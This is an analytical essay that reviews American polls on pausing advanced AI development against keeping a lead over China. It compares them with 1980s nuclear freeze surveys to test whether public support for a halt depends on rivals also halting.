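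The same public also seems willing to give up such weapons together with other countries. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% of Americans wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, enforced by an international agency. Respondents had first judged arguments on both sides, and between 60% and 64% found the opposing ones convincing, including the argument that limits on the United States and its allies could give enemies an advantage. Many people evidently saw the danger of stopping alone and still favoured a ban that applied to all countries.

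If the Gallup and Maryland results hold for the same population, at least 27% of Americans would both back the treaty and want their country to build the weapons if others built them first (74% + 53% − 100%). These people can't be like those who would stop regardless of what the rival did, but they could be like either Ruth or Tom, because neither poll included a question on whether the United States should keep to the ban if it could get away with breaking it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the Maryland sample as 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels, so the 27% is approximate.

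Weapons are an imperfect guide to superintelligence because a country can use its own weapons to deter an enemy that has them too, but a superintelligence that nobody controls wouldn't protect anyone. People who mainly fear losing control should therefore be less influenced by what China is doing than Gallup's respondents were. People who see superintelligence as a source of military power might react much as those respondents did.

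### An experiment on the arms race with China

In a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Zhang and Dafoe tested how arguments about an AI arms race affected people's views. They published the results in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. All respondents read that leading analysts believed an arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

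One group read nothing more. The other groups each read one of three short news articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official at the National Security Council. The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

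Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements:

- The United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that makes the arms race worse.
- The United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that means giving up some American advantages.

In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people on average weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. Of those who agreed with cooperating, 29% also agreed with investing more.

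The nationalist article and the one quoting Hawking had no clear effect. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27% in one place and call it slight in another, which would make sense if it was 0.27 points on the agreement scale. Respondents who read the Musk article also agreed more with cooperating than with investing, and were more likely to treat the two as alternatives.

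The weak correlation fits the conditional explanation, because someone might want to invest if China races and cooperate if China cooperates. But the correlation could also be weak because people answered each statement separately without comparing them. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it varied the arguments people read but didn't specify how China would respond. A direct test would have been to tell one group that China had agreed to cooperate and another that it had refused.

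The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, came closer in a later poll by asking Americans the same question twice, about policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. Support rose from 19% to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The 14-point rise matches Gallup's on weapons, but two thirds still didn't choose the fastest development. The project published these results by July 2024, before most of the polls on superintelligence.

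### Whether people would trust an agreement

People with Ruth's ranking would still refuse to pause if they expected China to cheat, and most Americans probably do. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% of respondents, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI, and only 4% trusted it a great deal. Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey were more optimistic, but their average estimate of the chance that the United States and China could cooperate was still only 40% to 48%, depending on the problem, which is below the two thirds in the example above.

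These figures measure trust without inspectors. The distrust might matter much less if people thought other countries could check what China was doing, as the 74% support for an enforced weapons treaty suggests. But the treaty question included the enforcement agency from the start, so it doesn't show how much support the agency added.

YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May poll of 1,068 adult citizens, found more opposition to sharing AI research with China than to sharing medical research. Only 10% thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 53% thought they should not. For medical research, 39% were in favour and 31% against. Yet more people wanted a closer relationship with China (35%) than a more distant one (15%).

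The published results don't include a question on a pause or an AI agreement, and opposition to sharing research isn't a good substitute for one. Ruth and Tom would both have good reason to oppose sharing, which would help China catch up, and to support a mutual pause, which would hold it back.

Polls on international rules give mixed results. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of registered voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) found more support for international governance in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. Their American respondents rated US dominance in AI as very important and disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance, but they preferred governance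 by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships.

The most careful study gives the conditional explanation less support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first.

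Britons preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. If Americans wanted restraint only when other countries shared it, international rules should have been clearly more popular with them. However, the proposals were for regulation in general, which doesn't necessarily make a country lose its lead, and they included no information about what rivals would do if the rules were only national. Across the seven countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where a country takes the greatest risk by restraining itself alone.

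An American lead could also make a mutual halt possible. Time reported on a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours a more cautious approach to AI. It found that 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible and outpace China. Someone in the first group could want the United States to lead because they want a halt, since a country that had fallen behind would find it harder to make others stop.

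### Whether "only if others do" is sincere

People who say their country should act only if others do may not care much about what others do. Climate policy can help test this because, like a pause, it asks countries to give something up for a shared benefit. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied opinion in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for limiting fossil fuels if and only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to pressure polluting countries through economic sanctions or public shaming, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

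Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found in 2013 that people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States were more likely to support a climate agreement when more countries took part. People can prefer a broad agreement to a narrow one and still want their own country to act if the agreement fails.

If opinion on AI works in the same way, many people who like a mutual pause would support a unilateral one too. Premise 4 would still hold for them, and they would have to decide whether to risk the lead. But a country that pauses AI alone could let a rival take control of a powerful technology, a risk it doesn't take when it cuts emissions alone and pays more for energy. The weapons polls are a closer comparison, and respondents in them took rivals into account.

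### The condition that pause questions leave out

The main difficulty with the conditional explanation is that most pause questions don't mention other countries. The only condition in Verasight's question was stronger regulations, and the only one in the Future of Life Institute's was proof of safety. Respondents may never have thought about whether other countries would pause too, so reading their answers as support for a mutual pause adds an assumption.

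Respondents may have been thinking of a worldwide halt, since "development should pause" can easily mean development everywhere, or equally of American companies, which dominate AI news in the United States. They may also have meant only that the technology worries them. Most respondents in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually, so people can support a pause without expecting one to happen or having worked out who would take part.

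Some evidence counts against the idea that support for a pause carries an unstated condition that other countries pause too. Most voters in a Change Research poll preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead, so those voters at least don't seem to require that China go along. But RAND's survey found widespread concern about a Chinese lead, which suggests that a pause in which only China continues would be unpopular. It doesn't show that people consider that outcome when a pollster asks only about a pause.

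No large published survey experiment seems to have varied whether China joins a pause. A pollster could easily run one by randomly giving each respondent one of four versions of the same question: a pause with no mention of other countries, an American pause while China continues, a pause that China has promised to join, and a pause that China has joined under inspection. About 390 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 60% to 50%, before allowing for weighting.

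If support is high for the inspected pause and falls sharply when China continues, then support does depend on what other countries do. Comparing the version that doesn't mention other countries with the other three would then show what people assume those countries will do. The difference in support between a promised pause and an inspected one would measure how much the public values verification. If support is about the same in all four versions, the conditional explanation is wrong, and people either want a pause whatever other countries do or aren't thinking about rivals at all.

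A survey could tell Ruth from Tom by also asking supporters of the inspected pause whether the United States should secretly continue if China had stopped and the United States could avoid getting caught. Both rankings are consistent, but a government that signed an agreement would need to know whether its voters wanted it to keep its word.

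## What people choose when safety and the lead are set against each other

Most questions about a pause don't mention its possible downsides. Trade-off questions make people choose between caution and something they might have to give up for it, such as speed or national leadership. In the strictest versions, respondents must assume premise 4, that halting development means giving up the lead. Agreement bias can't explain the results, because people choose between two positions. Even so, caution gets about 80% in some of these polls and loses in others.

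### Two polls from 2024

In May 2024, Dupont and colleagues published the American half of Public First's research, in which people chose between two national strategies. One was to stay at the technological frontier by developing AI rapidly, so that the United States would have the world's most powerful systems. The other was to develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead". Rapid development was the choice of 43%, while 35% chose responsible development and 22% didn't know.

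In late June, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,040 Americans and got a very different result. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

The 40-point difference probably comes from what each pollster meant by caution, since public opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in so short a time. AIPI's question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Someone worried mainly about China could readily choose that option, because it didn't imply that China would get ahead. In Public First's question, choosing caution meant accepting that China might get ahead.

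The sponsors' views may have influenced the wording. AIPI advocates a more cautious path for AI. Public First's report has a foreword by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who writes that the United States must stay on the frontier of AI development.

### Caution with and without a price

People choose caution most readily when the question mentions no drawback to it. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page release that names no sponsor, reports on an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September 2026. Asked what they prioritised most in AI, 76% chose safety and 12% innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a similar result from a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters in May. In that survey, 80% wanted regulation to put protecting the public interest first, and 19% promoting innovation.

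Support for safety barely changes when poll questions mention slower development. Gallup found 80% support for keeping safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% of respondents to the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% favoured rapid advances. Many people may see the delay as a benefit, since most Americans think AI is moving too fast.

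Mentioning China didn't change the result either. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development, to manage potential risks to the United States, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, the same as in the May poll, which set the public interest against innovation. The December question mentioned China only as a reason for rapid development, so voters could choose the careful approach and still believe the United States would stay ahead.

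The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) includes a similar question from its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents were told that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials had more recently become concerned about releasing the most advanced models without review. Given the choice, 69% wanted the government to focus on reviewing models before release, and 19% wanted it to avoid new requirements and help companies develop AI quickly.

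Opinion is more evenly split when caution means losing the lead. The America's New Majority Project poll asked people about rapid AI development before and after they considered a Chinese lead. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, while support for the fastest development rose to 33%. Because the same people answered both times, this is better evidence of how the prospect of a Chinese lead affects opinion than a comparison between separate polls. However, some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what the pollster was looking for.

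Respondents still favored limits by 17 points after the prompt. The project also asked directly about the two dangers, and 43% overall, but only 23% of Generation Z, agreed that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI would be a greater risk to safety than rapid development in the United States.

### Rules at the risk of the lead, and slowing at the risk of the lead

The two most recent polls that mention this trade-off seem to disagree. In one, Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. The firm had found a similar majority among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally. Its article gives no percentage for either result, so "a majority" could mean 51% or 70%.

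Politico's September 2026 poll, by contrast, found respondents split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity, even though 63% saw a real possibility that it could (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

Both polls presented losing the lead only as a possibility. The most important difference is probably that Change Research asked about rules and Politico asked about slowing down. People can support stricter rules and still expect American companies to cope, as they have with rules on cars and medicines. It is harder to imagine slowing down without falling behind. Politico also polled more than 2,000 adults, while Change Research polled only registered voters. The gap between the results may also be small, since a small majority and a near-even split could be just a few points apart.

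People who see AI as a danger to all of humanity may still hesitate to slow down because they think the danger is remote, or that it would be just as great if China built the technology. Those who think the latter would expect their country to lose the lead without making anyone safer if it slowed down alone.

### The polls compared

The table arranges the polls roughly by how much people would have to give up for caution. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or chose neither side, because only some pollsters offered those answers.

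| Poll | What caution meant | What it would cost | For caution | Other side | Unsure or neither | Caution among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety | Nothing stated | 76% | 12% | 11% | 86% |
| Fox News, May 2026 (Balara) | Protecting the public interest | Nothing stated | 80% | 19% | 1% | 81% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keeping safety rules | Possibly slower development | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |
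| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | Getting AI right | Possibly slower progress | 77% | 23% | – | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review before release | Less help for companies to develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Careful development | Only implied: staying ahead of China is the reason for speed | About 80% | About 20% | – | About 80% |
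| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | Keeping dangerous tools from enemies | Only implied: being first is the reason for speed | 75% in each party | – | – | – |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | Limits on development | Possible Chinese lead, raised beforehand | 50% | 33% | 17% | 60% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possible loss of the lead to China | A majority | – | – | – |
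| Politico, September 2026 (Goddard) | Slowing down | Possibly falling behind | Split | Split | – | – |
| Public First, US, 2024 (Dupont and colleagues) | Responsible development | Slowing down and letting others lead | 35% | 43% | 22% | 45% |

Differences in how pollsters handled unsure respondents explain little of the range in support for caution. Without those respondents, the share choosing caution still ranges from 90% in Gallup's poll to 45% in Public First's. But more people were unsure when the choice was harder. In Gallup's poll, 11% were unsure when asked to choose between rules and speed, compared with 22% when Public First asked people to choose between responsibility and the lead.

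Favorable wording doesn't explain the range either. It probably raises support for caution, since few people would choose careless development over careful development, or rushing over getting things right. But Public First used the word "responsibly" and the cautious option still lost, to an alternative that was also worded attractively because it promised the world's most powerful systems.

The polls' dates probably don't explain the differences either. The 2024 polls alone cover almost the whole range of results. Growing worry about AI since then might make people more willing to give up the lead, but Politico still found a split in September 2026, when fear of AI was high.

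People's choices seem to depend most on whether the cautious option itself includes falling behind. They may also depend on whether the loss is certain, since Public First asked about "letting" China lead, while Change Research softened the loss with "potentially". No pollster seems to have varied only that word, so its effect is a guess.

In Public First's British results, people preferred responsible development to being at the frontier by 4 points, while Americans facing nearly the same choice preferred the frontier by 8. This fits the idea that people are more reluctant to give up a lead they could realistically have. British and American support for restricting superintelligence looks about the same when the question doesn't mention how countries rank, but differs when it does.

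### Rating each aim separately

In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC asked adults to rate the importance of safety and competition separately. About 8 in 10 gave a high rating to keeping AI under human control, and slightly under half to competing with China. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that protecting workers was rated about as highly as human control. Most people also gave high ratings to minimising environmental harm and growing the economy, and about half to promoting innovation.

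Competition with China had the lowest rating of the six aims. If 8 in 10 rated human control highly, at most about 2 in 10 could have rated competition highly but not human control. Few Americans seem to care about beating China but not about whether people stay in control of AI.

Politico's split, from the same month, shows why caution might not win easily when the two aims conflict, despite that gap of over 30 points. Slowing down doesn't guarantee human control, and some people may feel that AI in the hands of a rival government would be out of their control too. Ratings also don't measure how much of one aim people would sacrifice for another. For example, a parent might rate safety above education and still let their child cycle to school.

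Only 8% of respondents in the same poll thought AI was developing too slowly, so the case for racing has to depend on what rivals might do.

### Democrats and Republicans

Republicans value US leadership in AI more than Democrats do, and there is some evidence that the parties split when caution threatens that lead. Goddard reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping a lead over other countries. Change Research found a clear partisan difference in April, although more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even if it risked China taking the lead.

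Politico also asked about pausing in its poll, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives the results by how respondents voted in 2024.

| View | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% |
| AI is advanced enough that development should pause | 58% | 44% |
| Keep building powerful AI because of its potential benefits | 28% | 40% |

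Harris voters favoured the pause by 30 points and Trump voters by only 4. If the sample included about 700 Trump voters, the margin of error on that 4-point difference would be around 7 points, so Trump voters were in effect evenly split. The two groups differed less on how dangerous they thought AI was than on whether they wanted a pause.

However, as Landymore describes it, the reason offered for continuing rather than pausing was AI's benefits, not China. The 14-point gap between Harris and Trump voters on the pause therefore can't be attributed to a stated fear of losing the lead. Trump voters may have thought of China anyway, or they may be more reluctant to have the government stop an industry.

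AIPI's June 2026 survey helps separate these explanations because the same voters answered questions that varied in how strict the policy was and whether the pollster mentioned rivals.

| Cautious position | Rivals mentioned? | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, against no regulation | No | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Formal safety review, against light-touch oversight | No | 76% | 64% | 12 |
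| Safety review, against helping companies develop AI quickly | Yes | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Temporary ban, against no regulation | No | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Safety standards shared with other countries (support or oppose) | Yes | 55% | 49% | 6 |

The gap between the parties was the same on the two questions about safety review, although only one mentioned foreign competitors. It was widest on the ban question, which mentioned no rivals. The question on shared standards included opponents' argument that China would continue without restrictions, and the gap there was only 6 points because Democratic support was lower too. With about 350 voters in each party, a difference of less than about 7 points could be chance. Still, these results suggest that Republicans object more to strict government intervention than to losing a race.

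The parties also agreed more in 2024, when AIPI found the same 75% in both. The America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats favoured limits before it mentioned China. In Public First's poll, people on the right were only slightly more likely to choose the frontier, and around a third of them still chose responsible development. Asking people to give up the lead for caution seems to divide people within each party at least as much as it divides the parties from each other.

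### Whether the choice is a false one

One objection to trade-off questions is that a country can be cautious without losing its lead, so the answers describe an imaginary situation. Some rules may hardly slow companies down, and an agreement could slow rivals too. AIPI's executive director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but think it's risky to let the industry do whatever it wants. He thinks most of them want development to continue with guardrails.

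Many voters seem to favour slowing China down, an option that trade-off questions leave out. If export controls work well enough, a country can be more careful at home and still stay ahead. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 64% supported restricting the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed it. Support was 72% among Republicans and 61% among Democrats. Change Research found in March 2025 that a majority wanted both to maintain America's lead and to slow China's AI development.

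Governments may have to choose between safety and the lead even if voters don't want to. A president deciding whether American companies should stop can't assume that China will stop too, or that it won't find its own chips. President Trump already cites China as his reason for resisting a slowdown. Polls that let people choose both safety and the lead don't help a government that can't deliver both. Voters who want a third option may still have to say which aim comes first if that option fails.

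The reply convinces me that pollsters are right to ask the question, but it leaves me less convinced that they have asked it well.

 

The Change Research and Public First polls don't specify how long the country would be behind or by how much, and a government would want to know both. A person might accept being second for six months but refuse to let China dominate the technology permanently, and neither poll let respondents make that distinction.

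Respondents may also disregard the trade-off a pollster stipulates. Public First asked people to explain their choices in a sentence or two, and several of the published explanations came from people who accepted the trade-off. A Republican man aged 55 to 64 saw China as a threat but thought his country could deal with it better than with AI running amok. Others who chose responsible development seemed to think the setback would be temporary. One young Republican woman wrote that a country that starts carefully can always accelerate later.

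On the other side, a Republican man in the same age group as the first thought other countries would have no limits and would pass the United States if it adopted any. He evidently believed premise 4 before the pollster stated it. No follow-up question asked whether people believed the stipulated trade-off, so some of the support for caution may come from people who expect to keep the lead anyway. The results would then overstate the public's willingness to give up the lead.

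### What the trade-off does to a pause

Few of these polls tested a pause, and support for milder forms of caution doesn't imply support for one. Quinnipiac University found in September that far more people support safety standards that might slow AI than want its development stopped. A majority for stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead, like the one Change Research found, could therefore include many people who would oppose a pause on the same terms.

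Politico found 48% support for a pause, well below the 64% that Bryson Gillette found a year earlier, even though neither question, as reported, mentioned a rival. Politico's respondents could instead choose to continue developing AI for its benefits, while Bryson Gillette's were asked only whether they supported or opposed a pause until AI is proven safe. Presenting the case for continuing alongside the case for pausing may have been enough to reduce a majority to a plurality.

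These two figures allow a rough estimate of support for a pause that would give up the lead. In the America's New Majority Project poll, considering a Chinese lead reduced support for limits by 16 points. An equal drop would leave support for a pause at between 32% and 48%. The true drop could be larger, because a pause gives rivals more time to catch up than limits do, or smaller, because people who want a pause may be more afraid of AI and harder to dissuade. Public First's 35% for responsible development lies near the bottom of this range.

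So premise 1, that most people want development halted, is probably false if a halt would certainly mean losing the lead. People who want a pause but would give it up if China would take the lead are still consistent, because they have ranked the two aims, as have people who would pause anyway. The people most likely to be torn are those who can't choose, about a fifth of the public in Public First's poll.

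## The nuclear freeze polls of the 1980s

In the early 1980s, pollsters asked Americans similar questions about nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union. Large majorities said they wanted the arms race halted, but the same public was unwilling to fall behind. Pollsters often specified what the Soviet Union would do, whereas those asking about an AI pause seldom say what rival countries would do. The nuclear polls therefore test whether support for a halt depends on other countries better than anything published on superintelligence.

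### The proposal and the dispute over who was ahead

In 1980, Randall Forsberg, who directed a disarmament research institute in Massachusetts, wrote a memorandum called "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Neither country would stop alone, each could check that the other had stopped, and both would keep the weapons they already had. Within two years, the idea spread from a few districts in western Massachusetts to organised campaigns in all 50 states, according to *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982).

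In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution for an immediate nuclear freeze. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner responded with a resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels", which President Reagan endorsed. Kennedy and Hatfield's supporters thought the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would preserve a balance. Jackson and Warner's supporters thought the Soviet Union led in important areas, so an immediate freeze would make its lead permanent.

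Each camp could find numbers to support its view. According to Lowenthal and Freedman, the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles, while the Soviet Union had more launchers and missiles that could carry heavier loads.

### What happened to support when the terms changed

In a CBS News/New York Times poll, 72% of Americans supported freezing both countries' nuclear arsenals at their present levels. Only 30% would have supported a freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982). At least 42% of adults therefore supported a freeze, but not one that favored the Soviets.

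Gallup found much the same in May 1983, when it interviewed 1,540 adults in person for the National Association of Evangelicals. It asked about a US–Soviet agreement for "an immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reports that 75% of non-evangelicals and 60% of evangelicals were in favour. Evangelicals were 17% of the sample, so overall support was about 72%. Only 22% of the general public favoured a unilateral freeze, so at least half of all adults wanted a freeze only if the Soviets joined it.

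Gallup asked whether the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection of their weapons, and about three quarters of the public thought they wouldn't. Nearly half of adults (72% + 76% − 100%) must therefore have supported a verifiable freeze while expecting the Soviets to refuse the inspections it would need. They expected this even though the Soviet government said it favoured a freeze, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. backs N-arms freeze* reported in November 1982. Gallup didn't report how many people supported a freeze that nobody could verify.

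The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* describes the clearest test, a Gallup survey of 1,547 adults in late 1982. Over half thought the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets also agreed to stop. Only minorities wanted to stop even if the Soviets didn't, or to keep building whatever the Soviets did.

| Terms of the freeze | Poll | Support |
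|---|---|---|
| Both countries, at present levels | CBS News/New York Times, 1982 | 72% |
| The Soviets would gain an advantage | CBS News/New York Times, 1982 | 30% |
| Both countries, immediate and verifiable | Gallup, May 1983 | About 72% |
| The United States alone | Gallup, May 1983 | 22% |
| The United States stops building if the Soviets agree to stop | Gallup for the Chicago Council, late 1982 | Over half |

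In the earlier example of two people who support an AI pause, Ruth would keep to a mutual pause and Tom would use it to take the lead. The late 1982 survey suggests that Ruth's position was the most common one on nuclear weapons, since someone like Tom should have wanted to keep building regardless of what the Soviets did. A few people like Tom may still have chosen the mutual option because they took it to mean a treaty their country would have to obey.

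Agreement bias can't explain these majorities. People who agree with whatever a poll proposes would also have supported the freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage, so they made up at most 30% of respondents. Even if they made up the full 30%, 60% of the other respondents supported the ordinary freeze (42 ÷ 70).

### The wish not to fall behind

Many of the people who wanted a freeze also wanted a strong military. *The Polls*, Tom W. Smith's 1983 review of surveys about the Soviet Union, found the public firmly committed to American military superiority. In Gallup's May 1983 poll, 43% approved of how Reagan was dealing with nuclear arms and 34% disapproved, although he opposed an immediate freeze. At least 15% of adults must have both approved of Reagan's approach and supported the freeze.

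Military superiority and a nuclear freeze are hard to combine. If two countries are level, a freeze keeps either from falling behind but also from pulling ahead. In late 1982, more Americans thought the United States and the Soviet Union were about equal militarily than thought either was stronger, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Those who saw the two as equal and wanted both a freeze and superiority would have had to give up one of them.

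The same survey suggests that most people liked the idea of being ahead of the Soviets but cared more about not being behind. Strong majorities preferred a freeze "right now if the Soviets would agree" to one only after the United States had built up its nuclear weapons further. Support for a larger defence budget had also fallen by about ten points since 1978, and the most common view was that spending should stay about the same.

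### A considered view or an artefact of the questions

Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble thought the public knew what it wanted. In *Public mood* (Foreign Affairs, 1984), they used opinion surveys to argue that Americans had come to understand that their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. Most people opposed communism, but they no longer saw the Soviets in black and white and didn't want to confront them. Yankelovich and Doble concluded that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms control agreements. If they were right, fear of war and distrust of the Soviets were compatible, because someone who felt both had reason to want an agreement with inspectors.

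Michael Hogan and Ted Smith argued in a 1991 article in Public Opinion Quarterly that support for the freeze was shallow and that pollsters' questions had done much to shape it.

The drop from 72% to 30% is not strong evidence for Hogan and Smith, because the pollsters had changed the policy as well as the wording. Someone can have a stable opinion and still support a freeze on some terms but not on others. To show that wording shaped the answers, a pollster would have to describe the same freeze in different words and get different results. Polls that described a freeze by both countries on acceptable terms found similar support, about 72% in both 1982 and 1983, although different organisations ran them.

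Other evidence does support Hogan and Smith. Time reported that the share of Americans who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons to protect itself fell from 71% in October 1982 to 59% in December, shortly after Reagan had argued for the new MX missile on television. The margin of error for comparing the two polls was 4.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. An opinion that moves 12 points in two months isn't very firm. But people didn't simply follow the president, since 51% opposed producing the MX and 35% supported it.

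Thomas Graham, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected questions from 74 national polls on defences against nuclear attack, taken between 1945 and 1985. Answers depended heavily on the wording, and he found that attitudes were partly stable and partly volatile. The same could be true of attitudes to the freeze. People's fear of war and distrust of the Soviets seem to have been stable, while their views on how many missiles were enough changed easily.

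The best argument for Hogan and Smith's side is that so many supporters thought the Soviets would never accept inspection. Jim Bell, a consultant who analysed the May 1983 poll, thought evangelicals had treated the question as hypothetical and meant that a freeze with inspection would be wonderful but was unrealistic. These doubts made the 72% a poor guide to what the public would accept if negotiations stalled. The figure still had meaning, because people can hold a sincere opinion about something they don't expect to happen.

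Yankelovich and Doble's reading therefore explains the freeze polls better. The answers changed with the terms, in the direction we would expect from people who feared war and distrusted the Soviets. Hogan and Smith were right to warn against the headline number, because a politician who saw only the 72% could easily have missed the conditions attached to it.

### What became of the majority

The freeze did well on the ballot. In 1982, about 30% of American voters could vote on it, in ten states and 37 cities and counties, according to Macmillan's *Documents 28.2 and 28.3 The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. Lowenthal and Freedman count 28 state and local measures in November, of which 25 passed. New Jersey's passed by 66% to 34%, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*.

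That is a comfortable win, but it is smaller than the share in Gallup's 1983 poll, where about 82% of the people who gave an opinion favoured a freeze. One state's voters may differ from the country's, and the polls may have overstated support among people who vote.

The measures were also easy to support. New Jersey's was only advisory, and it called for spending the money saved on human needs and tax cuts. The day after the vote, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that many voters had used the measures to express a general hope for less nuclear danger. It also credited the campaign's efficient organisers and the lack of organised opposition in many places. The foundation opposed the freeze, but it was right that a yes-or-no ballot leaves voters no room to add conditions. However, the measures it quotes from California and New Jersey specified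 a mutual and verifiable halt, so those voters did see the two main conditions.

In August 1982, the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a resolution for an immediate nuclear freeze with one that called for arms reductions before a freeze. In May 1983, after the midterm elections, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The Senate didn't agree to it, and the government never negotiated a freeze.

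In April 1982, the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the freeze, said it might become a kind of "nuclear right to life movement", with voters punishing legislators who opposed it. But in 1984, Reagan won 49 of 50 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze.

Reagan's victory shows that a majority of about 70% in the polls needn't decide an election. It doesn't show that people had changed their minds about the freeze, because voters also had the economy and much else to consider. According to Macmillan's description of a later history of the campaign, the movement declined after 1982 and faltered badly after Reagan proposed the "Star Wars" missile defence. Star Wars offered people protection without requiring them to trust the Soviets, which may have appealed to those who wanted a freeze but doubted that the Soviets would allow inspection. The description also says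 the movement had more influence than popular accounts suggest, because it changed the political conditions in which Reagan made foreign policy.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The share of Americans who doubt that China would keep an AI agreement is about the same as the share who thought in 1983 that the Soviets would refuse inspection. The freeze polls show that a majority can support a mutual halt even when this many people distrust the rival.

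The freeze polls also suggest that support for an AI pause could fall sharply if pollsters specified that China would gain from it. Support for the freeze fell by more than half when the question said the Soviets would gain. A proportional fall would take support for an AI pause from 64% to 27%, below the earlier estimate of 32% to 48%. The 27% figure is probably too low, since a nuclear disadvantage may seem more immediately dangerous than second place in AI.

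The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to parity. In 1982, the most common view was that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equal, so many people could see a freeze as fair. In Pew's 2026 survey, twice as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the two countries were level. Many of those who thought China was ahead would therefore see an AI freeze as locking in a rival's lead, which is what Jackson and Warner's supporters feared from a nuclear freeze.

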